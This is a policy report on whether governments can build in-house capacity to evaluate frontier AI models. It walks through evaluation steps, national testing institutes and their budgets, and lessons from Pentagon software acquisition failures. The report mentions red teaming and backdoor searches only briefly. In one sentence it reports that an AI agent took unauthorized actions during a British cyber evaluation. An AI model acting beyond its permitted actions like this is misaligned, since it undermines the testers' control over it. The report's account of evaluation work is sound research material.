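# Can governments build enough in-house technical capacity to evaluate advanced AI?

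## What testing an advanced AI model requires of a government

Since November 2023, several governments have set up bodies whose staff test the most capable AI models for dangers to the public. The few private companies that build these models know far more about them than any ministry does. Britain, the United States and the European Union, among others, now want to assess the models themselves, but it is an open question whether a state can hire, keep and organize enough specialists to do so. How many specialists it needs, and of what kind, depends on what the testing involves.

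A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so a model that qualifies this year probably won't next year. An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Safeguards are the refusals and filters that developers add to prevent misuse. *Pre-deployment testing* is evaluation before the developer releases the model, when the findings can still change the release. A *red team* is a group of testers who act as attackers to find weaknesses, for instance by trying to get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. *In-house capacity* means the people, computing power, access and working methods that a government itself controls, as opposed to what others sell or lend it.

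### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's network without human help. The testers first define the danger more exactly: who the attacker is, what that person can already do, where the person now gets stuck, and what the model would change. They also have to limit what they test. Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, started from three broad areas (misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems) and confined pre-deployment testing to the parts where it expected to add most. Its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), published after two years of testing, listed the areas as cyber security, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. The US Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, has different priorities. NIST's *Center for Advancing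 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes the center under its newest name, emphasizes "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and adds the search for hidden backdoors in foreign models.

Choosing which risk to test for requires a few experts in the relevant field, but no computing power or access to the model. The experts often need security clearance, because some of the best evidence on what attackers can and cannot do is classified. This gives a government an advantage that few companies have.

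Next the testers build the task. The cheapest kind is an automated benchmark, a fixed set of questions or exercises that a computer marks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), joint guidance from a group of national testing bodies, treats benchmarks as increasingly central because they scale to large numbers of results and test different models in similar ways. The testers need more than a benchmark to settle the question about the company network. They need an agent evaluation, in which the model gets tools such as a command line and works through many steps by itself. Engineers build a simulated network with machines, user accounts and security flaws, and hide a file that the model can reach only by completing the attack.

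A third design is the human uplift study, which measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance. Usually, some participants, picked at random, get the model and the rest work without it. This comparison comes closest to what a minister wants to know, but it needs volunteers, supervision and time. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on 16 expert interviews to explain how hard such trials are to run well. The method is also still unsettled, and NIST is taking comments on a draft guide to uplift evaluations until 22 February 2027.

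Building test tasks requires software engineers to work with specialists in the danger being tested. Nobody expects one agency to employ all of those specialists. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, assumes in its cost estimate for CAISI that partnerships with the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security will produce the tests on chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons. CAISI itself leads only unclassified evaluations, so people who write tests about nuclear weapons design need clearances and secure premises that most of CAISI's work does not require. Building tasks takes only ordinary computing power, but the test environment must be well isolated. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute described security changes to its test environment after an AI agent took unauthorized actions during a routine cyber evaluation.

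Testers also need access to the model. With the shallowest access, they send prompts and read the answers as any customer might. A developer can also provide a version with the safeguards switched off, the model's intermediate reasoning, and documents on how the company trained it. The deepest access includes the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the trained model. Before a closed model is released, British and American testers get as much of this access as the developer agrees to give. They need no permission to test open-weight models, which anyone may download, and CAISI has evaluated several Chinese ones, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

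How much computing hardware a government needs depends on its access to the model. If the model stays on the developer's machines, the government pays for usage and for the servers that run the simulated network. If it wants to hold the weights, it needs its own cluster. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which proposes a much larger CAISI, cites an estimate of 128 to 512 top-end chips for this purpose, far fewer than the 16,000 Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. Securing the weights is harder than obtaining the chips. A rival state that stole the weights would have the model itself, so the proposal calls for a facility that has no connection to outside networks and can resist foreign intelligence services. It urges immediate planning because such a facility takes a long time to prepare. In the Federation's view, CAISI could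 not responsibly host model weights without one.

Once testers have access to the model, they try to draw out its full ability, which specialists call elicitation. A first run tends to understate what a model can do. Much depends on the scaffolding, the software that gives the model tools, keeps its notes and lets it retry, and the Institute for Progress stresses that only experiment will show which setup works best. If the model failed to enter the simulated network because its scaffolding cut off a long command, the testers would report a weakness that a real attacker could fix in an afternoon. Nearly all such mistakes are falsely reassuring because they make the model look less capable than it is. Avoiding them takes engineers who work with frontier models every day, the people AI companies most want to hire. It also takes a version of the model without safeguards, since otherwise the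 test measures the model's willingness as much as its ability. Elicitation can also require a lot of computing power, because each new setup means another full round of attempts.

Scoring an evaluation takes human judgment. In automated evaluations, a second language model often scores the answers, and people have to check its scoring. Evaluators also have to read what the tested model did. According to the Institute for Progress, this can mean going through hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem, brute-forced it, or failed because the question was faulty.

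If the model enters the network in 8 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 50% and 94%. For *n* independent attempts with success rate *p*, the standard error is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), so a hundred attempts at the same rate would narrow the margin to about eight percentage points either way, at ten times the cost. Tests with many different questions are harder to analyze because the questions vary in difficulty. NIST recommends generalized linear mixed models for these tests, and has tried them on 22 language models and three common benchmarks. The simplest of these mixed models sets the log-odds of a right answer, log(*p*/(1−*p*)), equal to the language model's ability plus the question's easiness, and treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool. NIST found that in many cases this method estimates uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.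 The AI Security Institute reduces the cost of testing with an open-source tool that continues a test where the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is good enough. Scoring therefore requires a statistician, patient readers, some computing power for marking, and security clearance where the right answers are themselves dangerous to know.

Testers still have to work out what the score means. An 80% success rate is alarming if a skilled human team would need a month to break into the same network, but much less so if a novice with free software could do it in a day. NIST lists missing human baselines and results reported without error bars among the field's open problems. Testers also have to judge how closely the simulation resembled a real target, including whether it had defenders and whether its flaws were ones that real companies leave open. This stage needs little equipment,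 but it requires the same security-cleared specialists as the first step, and people senior enough to tell a minister that a striking number means little.

The last step is to report the results, with separate reports for different readers. The developer needs enough detail to fix the problem, officials need a conclusion they can act on, and the public gets what can be disclosed. techUK (2024), the trade association of the British technology industry, reported that the AI Security Institute would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, and that it meant its results as early warnings, not as verdicts that a model is safe or unsafe. The institute has explained that it cannot publish everything because results often contain sensitive material. Reporting therefore requires lawyers who understand trade secrets, writers who understand the tests, and officials with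 the security clearance to read classified findings.

Staff are the main expense across the whole sequence. The Institute for Progress, which argues for a bigger CAISI, estimates that a properly equipped center would cost $84 million a year. It estimates computing at only 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, and outside contracts and grants at another 10%. Holding model weights on government premises adds large upfront costs. The Federation of American Scientists, whose proposal includes a facility for this, estimates setup costs of $155 million to $275 million before the first year of operation.

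### Building, buying, testing and overseeing

Arguments about whether governments "understand technology" tend to conflate four jobs. The first is building software, where civil servants write and maintain the system themselves. The second is buying it, which is called acquisition in defense. The department has to specify what it wants, choose a supplier and decide whether to accept the product. It does this well only as an *informed buyer*, a client with enough technical knowledge of its own to question and reject what a supplier offers. The third is testing a model that someone else has built for a market in which the government may not be a customer. The fourth is overseeing the companies by setting duties for them, demanding information and punishing breaches.

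The same people sometimes do more than one of these jobs. UK AISI, the British institute, wrote an open-source evaluations platform called Inspect, so its testers are also builders on a modest scale. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, to support evaluation during procurement, so it has a role in buying as well as testing. But skill in one job is weak evidence of skill in another. We can learn something about a government's engineers and contracts from a botched payroll system, but little about whether a team of fifty could find a dangerous ability in someone else's model. Good testing is also not enough for oversight. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes American testers with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington whom neither officials nor companies have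 any legal duty to heed.

### Three standards for "enough"

"Enough" capacity can mean at least three things, and a government may have reached one of them while falling well short of the next.

1. **It can judge a developer's own safety report.** Its staff can read the document that a company publishes with a new model and tell whether the tests fit the danger, whether the elicitation was serious, and whether the conclusions follow. A few experienced people can do this without computing power or special access, although they depend on what the company chose to write down.
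2. **It can repeat the developer's tests.** Its staff can run the same or equivalent evaluations and see whether the numbers hold. That takes access to the model, engineers, a working test environment, and enough detail about the company's setup to copy it.
3. **It can find what the developer missed.** Its staff can think of dangers that the company did not consider, build tests for them, and draw out abilities that the company's own engineers failed to draw out. This takes everything above, together with time and some source of knowledge that the company lacks.

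The standards apply to each danger separately. A weapons laboratory with secret knowledge of nuclear design might catch what a developer missed in that field but have nothing useful to contribute on cyberattacks. The standards also require different mixes of resources. Money alone will buy much of the ability to repeat tests, but finding what others missed depends more on a few unusual people and how early they see the model.

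### The testing bodies

Britain and the United States founded their institutes in 2023, and others followed. For the remaining bodies, the table lists the host and any money announced at their founding.

| Body | Founded | Host | Staff and budget | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | November 2023 | Cabinet Office (since July 2026) | Over 100 technical staff; £66m a year, with £120m more announced in October 2026 | No |
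| CAISI (United States) | 2023 | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Less than a third of UK AISI's staff; $10m a year, or about $15m with a loan | No |
| EU AI Office | 2024 | European Commission | Over 125 staff in 2025, across all its tasks | Yes |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Industry ministry | C$50m over five years | No |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | — | No |
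| Singapore AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | — | No |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | 2025 | Electronics and IT ministry, with partner universities | — | No |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Announced 2025 | Industry ministry | A$29.9m | No |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | 2025 | A network of existing institutes | — | No; a separate regulator registers models |

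Both of the older bodies have changed their names. The British one became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The American one has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and pointed it more towards national security and foreign models. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This followed the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. Philosophers use the term for a machine that far exceeds human ability, but in the center's name it means what "AI"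 meant before. This report uses CAISI from here on because that name remains more familiar.

Published comparisons of the British and American budgets differ because some count a loan to the American body, CAISI. Britain's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year, or about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth more than £1.5 billion. CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress and had a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal years 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal computer projects. The Institute for Progress and Transformer include the loan to arrive at about $15 million, and Transformer therefore says the British body has almost six times the money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center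 for AI safety* (2026) leaves the loan out and puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British, though one-ninth would be closer at that exchange rate. Since fiscal year 2026 ended in September, the $10 million figure is probably the better description of December 2026.

The $10 million appropriation would pay for fewer than thirty technical employees, with nothing left for computing, because the Institute for Progress estimates the full cost of each at about $350,000 a year. It estimates that even a minimal version of the center, able to run only basic evaluations, would cost $26 million. The White House has asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises UK AISI an additional £120 million but does not say over how many years. The money would nearly triple the institute's £66 million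 annual budget if spent in one year, but would raise it by only a little over a third if spread evenly over five.

UK AISI has also changed departments. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when Andy Burnham broke up that department in his first week as prime minister. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), published on 22 July, responsibility for the institute moves to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, placed it more specifically under the new prime ministerial unit there. The two accounts are compatible because the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet includes Number 10 and the core of the Cabinet Office. The institute's website still named the abolished department in October, but the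 page was probably out of date, since the Cabinet Office was by then announcing the institute's work in its own press releases.

CAISI has also moved closer to its head of government, though less formally, and it officially remains part of NIST. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House. In November, two former officials told ABC News that the center's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

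## What forty years of defense software failures show about technical judgment in government

The Pentagon was paying private companies to write complex software decades before any government tested AI models. Much of that software was delivered late, and some was never delivered. Repeated audits and inquiries by Congress and the Pentagon into the reasons show civil servants trying to judge the work of people who know far more about it than they do. Testers of AI models are in a similar position, because they also have to decide whether to believe what developers tell them about their own work.

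### How a client loses control of a program

To be an informed buyer, a department needs staff who can estimate costs independently and inspect work in progress, though they don't have to be able to build the system. The Defense Science Board (1987), a panel of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense, reported that in the best military software programs it saw, the government's own software staff was about 10% the size of the contractor's. At that ratio, a contractor with 500 programmers would face about 50 officials who understood programming. The board added that few program offices reached this ratio. It is a rough guide to how many such staff a buyer needs, but it doesn't prove that more staff would have rescued the bad programs.

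A client without such people usually starts to lose control before it signs the contract. In the board's view, working out what the software must do is the hardest part of building it, and designers and users have to do it together over several rounds. Officials who can't take part in that work tend to write either a vague list of wishes or an enormous specification whose cost nobody has checked. The supplier then fills each gap in whatever way suits its price, and the client has little basis to object.

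Such a client also has no estimate of its own, so the winning bid becomes the budget. Bidders have reason to be optimistic when a low price wins the contract and the buyer can't easily leave afterwards. The client may not even be able to tell whether a bidder is competent. *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Defense Software* (Hansen and Nesbit, 2000) described a program that needed more than two million lines of code and went to a contractor with no meaningful software development experience.

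Once work begins, the supplier writes the progress reports. It may truthfully report that 90% of the modules are finished, but that figure is almost useless to the client if the remaining 10% have to make the others work together. An engineer on the client's side would ask for the defect records. If testers find 200 new faults a week and programmers fix 150, the backlog grows by 50 a week and the real delivery date moves further away, whatever the supplier reports. A client that can't read those records discovers the problem at final testing, when parts that passed their separate tests fail together. By then it has spent most of the money, and only the supplier understands the system.

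### The official studies

In 1982 a joint task force of the armed services drew on existing studies and project managers' observations. It concluded that software could help keep the American military ahead but that the Pentagon's many problems with software endangered that lead, according to a summary in *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

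Five years later a Defense Science Board task force led by the computer scientist Frederick Brooks argued that the major problems with defense software lay in management, not technology. Later panels have mostly repeated that diagnosis. Pentagon rules followed the "waterfall" model, in which officials fix the whole specification, ask for bids and only then have the system built. The task force wanted early prototypes that users could try, but found that the governing directive essentially forbade them.

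Its advice on people was more unusual. The number of officers qualified in software had stayed flat for a decade while military software grew exponentially, and Brooks's Defense Science Board group expected civilian employers to keep hiring them away. It therefore told the services to assume they would never have more such officers. The group thought these scarce experts would be more useful judging software than building it, so it advised the services to phase out writing software themselves and use the officers they had to oversee contractors.

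The Defense Science Board's *Acquiring Defense Software Commercially* (1994) listed 18 studies, plans and workshops since 1981 and noted that most of their recommendations had not been carried out. It reported a shortage of qualified software staff at every level, training that reinforced the wrong approaches, and turf battles that blocked reform. One slide read "Something May Actually Get Done" and cited the leadership's new interest in acquisition reform as a reason for hope.

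Hansen and Nesbit's task force reviewed 134 recommendations from six studies published between 1987 and 1998. By 2000, the Pentagon had put 3 into practice and written 18 into policy. The task force thought most of the other 113 were still sound, and called the failure to act on them perhaps its most relevant finding. Its own recommendations included mandatory training for program managers and a review by independent experts at least every six months.

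The Defense Science Board studied the subject again in 2018 and found, by the National Academies' summary, that commercial firms had gained from building software in small, repeated steps, while the government's practices and rewards held its contractors back from doing the same. In a February 2019 draft of *Software is Never Done*, the Defense Innovation Board, another Pentagon advisory panel, complained that countless studies had changed little and remarked that the 1987 report had "pretty much said it all". Unlike Brooks, however, the panel wanted the services to create careers for their own software developers, with special recruitment, promotion and pay. It also argued that rules written for aircraft carriers and fighter jets don't suit software, which needs constant revision.

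The National Academies' committee of 2025 numbered its main findings, which National Academies summarized as follows:

1. The Pentagon has to change its programs and practices if its new approval route for software, one of the recent reforms, is to succeed.
2. Wide use of that route would make software easier to adapt, but it needs far more flexible budgets and contracts.
3. Adaptability and security support each other, because both depend on good architecture and early, automated testing.
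4. Mathematical proof that software is correct has become practical, at least for critical components.
5. Military software faces harsher demands than commercial software, yet it may run for years before an enemy attacks it, so simple bugs can survive until a battle.

The National Academies committee also criticized the Pentagon for giving suppliers too little reason to make systems adaptable and secure. It objected that program leaders often have to develop prototypes and finished products on one budget, that secrecy keeps developers from learning how people will use a system and what threatens it, and that most large programs are too tightly integrated to change easily. It found that program leaders' real technical knowledge too often dates from very early in their careers, and that they have since mastered the process of keeping a program funded instead.

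The agreement among these panels is weaker evidence than it looks because later panels read the earlier reports, and most relied on briefings and their members' own experience. The 1994 board admitted it lacked credible figures to support the belief that commercial projects did better. Several of its members came from defense contractors, which stood to benefit from the lighter contract rules the board favored. Audits of single programs give firmer evidence because auditors can compare what officials knew with what they told their superiors.

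### Who knew what in four programs

In 2003 the Army began developing Future Combat Systems, a family of armored vehicles, drones and sensors linked by one network. Army leaders thought they had too few qualified people to manage a program that large, so they hired Boeing, in partnership with the technology contractor SAIC, as "lead systems integrator" to help choose the other contractors and oversee their work. In 2007 auditors working for Congress warned that the Army had become so involved in joint decisions with Boeing that it might lose its ability to provide oversight.

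Independent cost analysts gave the Army a second opinion, putting the program above $200 billion, but the Army stood by a figure of about $160 billion. The estimated amount of software almost tripled, from about 34 million lines of code to 95 million. Defense Secretary Robert Gates canceled the program in 2009, after the Army had spent roughly $18 billion. He objected partly to the vehicles' design, which he thought ignored what the Army had learned from roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Army had used borrowed expertise to start a program that its own staff could not manage, and it then depended on the company it was supposed to supervise.

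The Air Force's trouble with its Expeditionary Combat Support System (ECSS) had more to do with not understanding its own organization. ECSS was meant to replace hundreds of old supply and maintenance systems with one commercial package, which could work only if the Air Force changed its procedures to fit the software. The Air Force canceled ECSS in November 2012 after spending $1 billion on what one top manager called "negligible" capability, according to Federal Times' *Report details factors behind flameout on $1B Air Force logistics project* (2013).

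Two inquiries into ECSS reached different verdicts. According to Federal Times, the Air Force's own team blamed muddled governance, badly handled change and frequent turnover of leaders, but judged that the service could reuse much of the work and denied that ECSS was "the failure people think it was". Senate investigators under Carl Levin and John McCain were harsher in 2014. They counted six program managers in eight years, and found that the Air Force had identified resistance to change as a risk at the outset and then failed to deal with it. When the Air Force cancelled the program, it estimated that delivering about a quarter of the original scope would cost another $1.1 billion and take until at least 2020. The Senate's account is probably more reliable, since the Air Force was reviewing its own conduct.

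The best-documented case is OCX, the planned replacement for the ground system that controls the GPS satellites. The Air Force gave Raytheon an $886 million development contract in February 2010 and estimated that the whole program would cost $3.5 billion. It originally expected to finish in early 2016, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office.

GAO's *GPS* (2015), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office, found that the Air Force had started development before completing the preliminary reviews. In 2012 the Air Force sped up the work to meet an optimistic launch schedule, even though problems and costs were already growing. In 2013 it paused to fix what it believed were the root causes. By 2015 the system needed $1.1 billion more and four more years than planned. Part of the trouble began with the contract. According to Inside GNSS's *GAO*, a trade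 magazine's account of the audit, Raytheon had expected the Air Force to waive certain cybersecurity requirements, as it had on earlier programs. The Air Force never granted those waivers.

The Air Force also received independent assessments of OCX, yet it consistently gave the Office of the Secretary of Defense a rosier account of progress than those assessments supported. GAO recommended a more robust independent assessment, and the Pentagon agreed but replied that it had already done enough. In 2019, when costs had grown by $2.5 billion and about two years of work supposedly remained, GAO found that there was still no plan to independently check the full schedule. GAO's *DOD Space Acquisitions* (2019) reported that OCX and three other space programs had struggled to involve the people who would use their software.

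The Space Force, which had taken over GPS from the Air Force, accepted OCX in July 2025 after years of factory testing. It then began extensive tests of OCX with the satellites, antennas and receivers. In March, Bloomberg Government's *More Problems Found in RTX’s GPS Satellite Control System* (2026) reported that these tests had found faults in every subsystem. The Pentagon's acquisition chief canceled the program on April 17, 2026. U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* put the cost at about $6.27 billion as of January, including the government's own testing and support, while Bloomberg Government described OCX as a $7.6 billion program. The Space Force will keep upgrading the old control system.

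Britain's National Audit Office has documented a case in which the buyer had no way to check the software it had bought. In 1995 the Ministry of Defence ordered eight Chinook Mk3 helicopters, which cost about £259 million. The contract did not provide for the analysis of cockpit software code and documentation that British standards required as proof of safety. When the helicopters arrived in 2001, officials could not certify them for normal flying, even though the software may have been sound, and the fleet stayed out of service for years.

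### The acquisition workforce shrinks and regrows

During the 1990s, as defense budgets fell after the Cold War, the Pentagon cut its acquisition workforce by half. Its inspector general counted about 460,000 people in 1990 and 230,000 in 1999, although the number of purchases they handled rose slightly. According to a 2008 article by the National Contract Management Association, about half of those who remained were within five years of retirement.

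The workforce grew again after 2008, when Congress set up a fund for hiring and training. It rose from about 126,000 in 2008 to more than 150,000 in 2015, by a count that excludes many of the people in the inspector general's figures. The Center for Naval Analyses judged in 2016 that the Pentagon had reversed the decline of the 1990s and brought in more early- and mid-career staff. The Congressional Research Service noted the same year that acquisition spending had grown faster than the workforce and contracts had become more complex. The National Academies included both findings in its table of earlier studies.

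The timing of the workforce cuts only partly fits the failures. The Army and the Air Force launched Future Combat Systems and ECSS in 2003 and 2004, when the workforce was still depleted, and the Army cited its lack of staff. But Brooks's group had described the shortage of software specialists in 1987, before the cuts began, and OCX failed even though it went to contract in 2010, after the workforce had begun to grow again. The workforce totals also count contracting officers, auditors and logisticians along with engineers, so the workforce could grow by tens of thousands without gaining many people able to question a software supplier.

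### Do private companies do better?

Large private software projects also fail often. Hansen and Nesbit's task force concluded in 2000 that defense and commercial software appeared to succeed and fail at equivalent rates. It relied on a survey by the Standish Group, a research firm, in which 16% of projects finished on time and on budget, 31% were canceled, and 53% ran late and over budget, with costs typically growing by 89%. Completed projects had only 61% of the features originally planned.

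The Standish figures are weak evidence that government and commercial projects do equally well, because they pool the two groups. They also date from the mid-1990s, and software researchers have since criticized how Standish defined success. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier used a better sample of 1,471 technology projects in a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article. They found an average cost overrun of 27%, but one project in six overran by about 200%. They saw little difference between public and private projects, although about nine in ten of their cases came from public agencies.

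Defense and commercial software projects may differ more in how much money each failure loses than in how often they fail. Hansen and Nesbit reported that commercial firms limited their losses better by setting clear decision points, cutting features to protect the schedule, and ending projects that missed their goals. The task force found these habits almost nonexistent in defense programs. If two organizations each cancel 31 of every 100 projects, but one stops after spending $50 million on each and the other after $1 billion, they have the same failure rate, but the second loses twenty times as much. OCX ran for sixteen years after the contract award, and the Air Force kept ECSS going for eight.

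The National Academies committee was more favorable to industry, and thought commercial vendors might well do better than government programs at producing software that is reasonably secure and easy to change. But its examples were companies such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft. The committee itself said vendors must "succeed or die", so a comparison with today's leading vendors leaves out the ones that failed.

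### Rival explanations

Some of the failures were due to size. Defense systems tend to be more complex than commercial ones, and the share of a combat aircraft's functions that require software rose from 35% in the F-14 of 1975 to 80% in the F-22 of 2000, according to Hansen and Nesbit's report. GPS allows an unusually direct comparison between a large project and a series of small ones. In 2015 GAO reported that the old control system could not run the newest satellites and that the Air Force needed OCX for that. Engineers later gave the old system this ability through two modest upgrades, which also provided a basic version of the jam-resistant military signal, according to DOT&E. The upgrades did less than the Air Force had planned for OCX, but they worked. The size of a project is partly the buyer's choice, though, and recognizing that a program could proceed in smaller steps takes technical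 judgment.

Budget and procurement rules also did harm. For years they required a fixed specification at the start, when the buyer knows least. A National Academies committee found that programs must also declare their capital needs when they begin, and that budget cuts often postpone the yearly updates that would keep a system current. But these rules cannot fully explain why some programs fail and others don't, because they apply to good programs too. The same committee praised the Navy's Aegis air-defense system and its submarine software, for example. The Defense Innovation Board said that software projects can succeed under the existing system, but only through enormous effort and creativity.

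Incentives account for failures that the rules don't explain. In 2000 a defense contractor typically earned a profit of no more than 15% and faced little penalty for poor work, whereas a commercial supplier might earn 30% but could quickly lose the contract. Officials also have weak incentives, because the officer who promised a system has usually moved through several other posts by the time it arrives. A review board that examined OCX in July 2015 named high turnover among government staff as a root cause, along with an unrealistic schedule, poor engineering practice at Raytheon, misunderstood security requirements and an overcomplicated scheme of contract rewards. Most of these causes have more than one possible explanation. An unrealistic schedule, for example, can come from ignorance, or from knowing that a realistic one would lose the program its funding.

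The best evidence that lack of skill causes failures is a 1989 study by the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board, which examined 17 major software systems. It found that success or failure depended mainly on how much experience the combined team of buyers and developers had with similar systems. The sample is small, and experienced teams may have chosen the easier projects, but this is the only study in the series that compared successes with failures to find what separated them.

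The Army has spent more than $100 million trying to modernize the software that directs its artillery, with few tangible results. A National Academies committee said this happened because the Army picked contractors for their programming skill without enough regard for whether they understood artillery.

A stronger technical staff might have questioned Raytheon's assumption about the security waivers in 2010, when it would have been cheap to correct. More expertise would probably have helped less with the overstated progress reports, because the Air Force already had independent assessments that contradicted them and could decide how much of the bad news to pass on.

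## What reforms of defense software changed

Since the late 2010s the Pentagon has tried to prevent such failures with new rules for buying software and new units that write it in-house. Reformers have also urged it to find more people who can judge software. Some programs now work differently, but it is harder to tell whether software arrives sooner or works better, because the Pentagon publishes few results that outsiders can check.

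### New rules: the software acquisition pathway

In 2020, a year after Congress called for it, the Pentagon introduced the software acquisition pathway, a separate approval route for software. *Transforming Acquisition for Speed, Agility, and Effectiveness* (O'Hearn and Smith, 2026) reports that the idea grew out of the Defense Innovation Board's study and that officials tried it in pilot programs before writing the rules.

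The older route treats software much like a ship or a tank. According to an article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*, a major program begins with an analysis phase, in which officials choose a concept and turn a gap in military ability into requirements for a specific system. The next phase can include prototypes and preliminary designs, and more phases and formal reviews follow. This process largely follows the waterfall model that Brooks's group criticized in 1987. The National Academies committee found that when users' needs changed, the program office could respond only by renegotiating the contract, which added cost and delay.

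The pathway uses a shorter sequence:

1. The program enters a planning phase with a signed decision memo and a draft statement of needs, which describes in general terms what users want and leaves the details open. It skips the joint requirements process, a Pentagon-wide review of what each system must do, as Lofgren (2020), in *New defense policy released for Software Acquisition Pathway*, pointed out.
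2. The program office and the users sign an agreement on how users will take part in development.
3. In the execution phase, developers build a minimum viable product, an early version that users can try, and then a first release fit for real operations. They have one year from first committing development money to show that the software is usable in operations.
4. Testing and security certification go on during development, and Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* tells programs to automate them as far as practicable.
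5. Users regularly assess whether the software has been worth the money, and developers use the answers to plan the next release.

Under these rules, a misunderstanding like Raytheon's over the OCX security waivers should surface early. Department of Defense test guidance describes two versions of the pathway, one for applications that run on commercial hardware and one for software embedded in weapons. A weapon can stay on the older route while its software moves to the new pathway.

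Few programs used the pathway while it was voluntary. In March 2025 the acquisition specialist Peter Modigliani put the number at about 85 of roughly 2,000, or 4%, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Experts*. *Two vastly different Army programs prepare for Software Acquisition Pathway* (Christ, 2025) lists office systems among the Army's users, such as its software for recruiting and for foreign arms sales. The Defense Science Board had reported in 2024 that no weapons program had adopted the pathway.

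On March 6, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the pathway the "preferred" route for all software development in business and weapons programs. He also made two fast contracting methods the default. One lets officials invite companies to offer commercial products for a stated problem, and the other lets them sign agreements outside the normal procurement regulations. Federal Times' *Hegseth mandates streamlined software acquisition approach in new memo* reported that he forbade the services to add restrictions beyond what the law requires. Two weeks later, the journalist Courtney Albon found officials and executives hopeful and anxious about the order, and noted that its tools had existed for years but few programs had used them.

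The order has had only a small effect on the largest programs. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive weapons programs. An Army fighting vehicle, a ground system for missile-warning satellites, and a new generation of military GPS receivers reported using the pathway, up from no programs the year before. The satellite and GPS programs moved to it after their five-year rapid prototyping efforts expired, so the order may have had little to do with those moves. The count of three may also be slightly low. The Air Force told GAO that it had moved all its F-22 software modernization to the pathway in October 2025, but GAO lists the F-22 sensor program under another pathway.

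Most programs that use modern methods do so outside the pathway. GAO counted 51 programs that build software in short cycles with regular feedback, down from 55 a year earlier. Of the 51, 48 were on other routes. GAO has warned that officials on those routes may be unable to oversee such work properly, because the Pentagon's requirements rules are still written for a fixed specification. It recommended changes, which the Pentagon has not yet made.

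Programs that do join often keep their old habits. O'Hearn and Smith of the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research center, describe teams that copied their old, detailed requirements into the template for the new statement of needs. Others signed user agreements with people too far removed from the daily work, or learned about delays too late because the developers' metrics hid the risk.

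It is still unclear whether the pathway delivers software faster. A senior defense official said that pathway programs reach a minimum viable product in less than a year, according to Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Modern Software Acquisition to Speed Delivery, Boost Warfighter Lethality*. But the rules already set a one-year limit, and an early version can meet it without being very useful. GAO found that the average time to deliver a capability in major programs had risen to more than 12 years, though that figure includes hardware and is weak evidence about the pathway. Pathway programs send data to the Pentagon twice a year so that it can judge how well the pathway works. The number of programs is also hard to find. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, a paper by a company that sells AI to the military, cites a recent estimate of one hundred programs out of thousands and recommends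 that the Pentagon publish the actual number.

Most of what has followed the order is further guidance. The Department of Defense promised scorecards with continuous performance data in its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025. Bennet (2026) reported in *US Army to Prioritize CSOs, OTAs In Software Acquisition* that an August 2026 Army memo gave priority to the two fast contracting methods. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that Pentagon procedures for AI-assisted software took effect on September 8. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, found that the pathway generally suits programs whose product contains AI but gives them weak direction on AI-specific controls.

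### New units: Kessel Run and the software factories

The Air Force's best-known attempt to write its own software followed a failed contract. In the 2010s, Northrop Grumman was building AOC 10.2, an upgrade for air operations centers, the headquarters where officers plan air campaigns. The Air Force canceled the upgrade in July 2017, when it was years late and its estimated development cost had roughly doubled to about $745 million.

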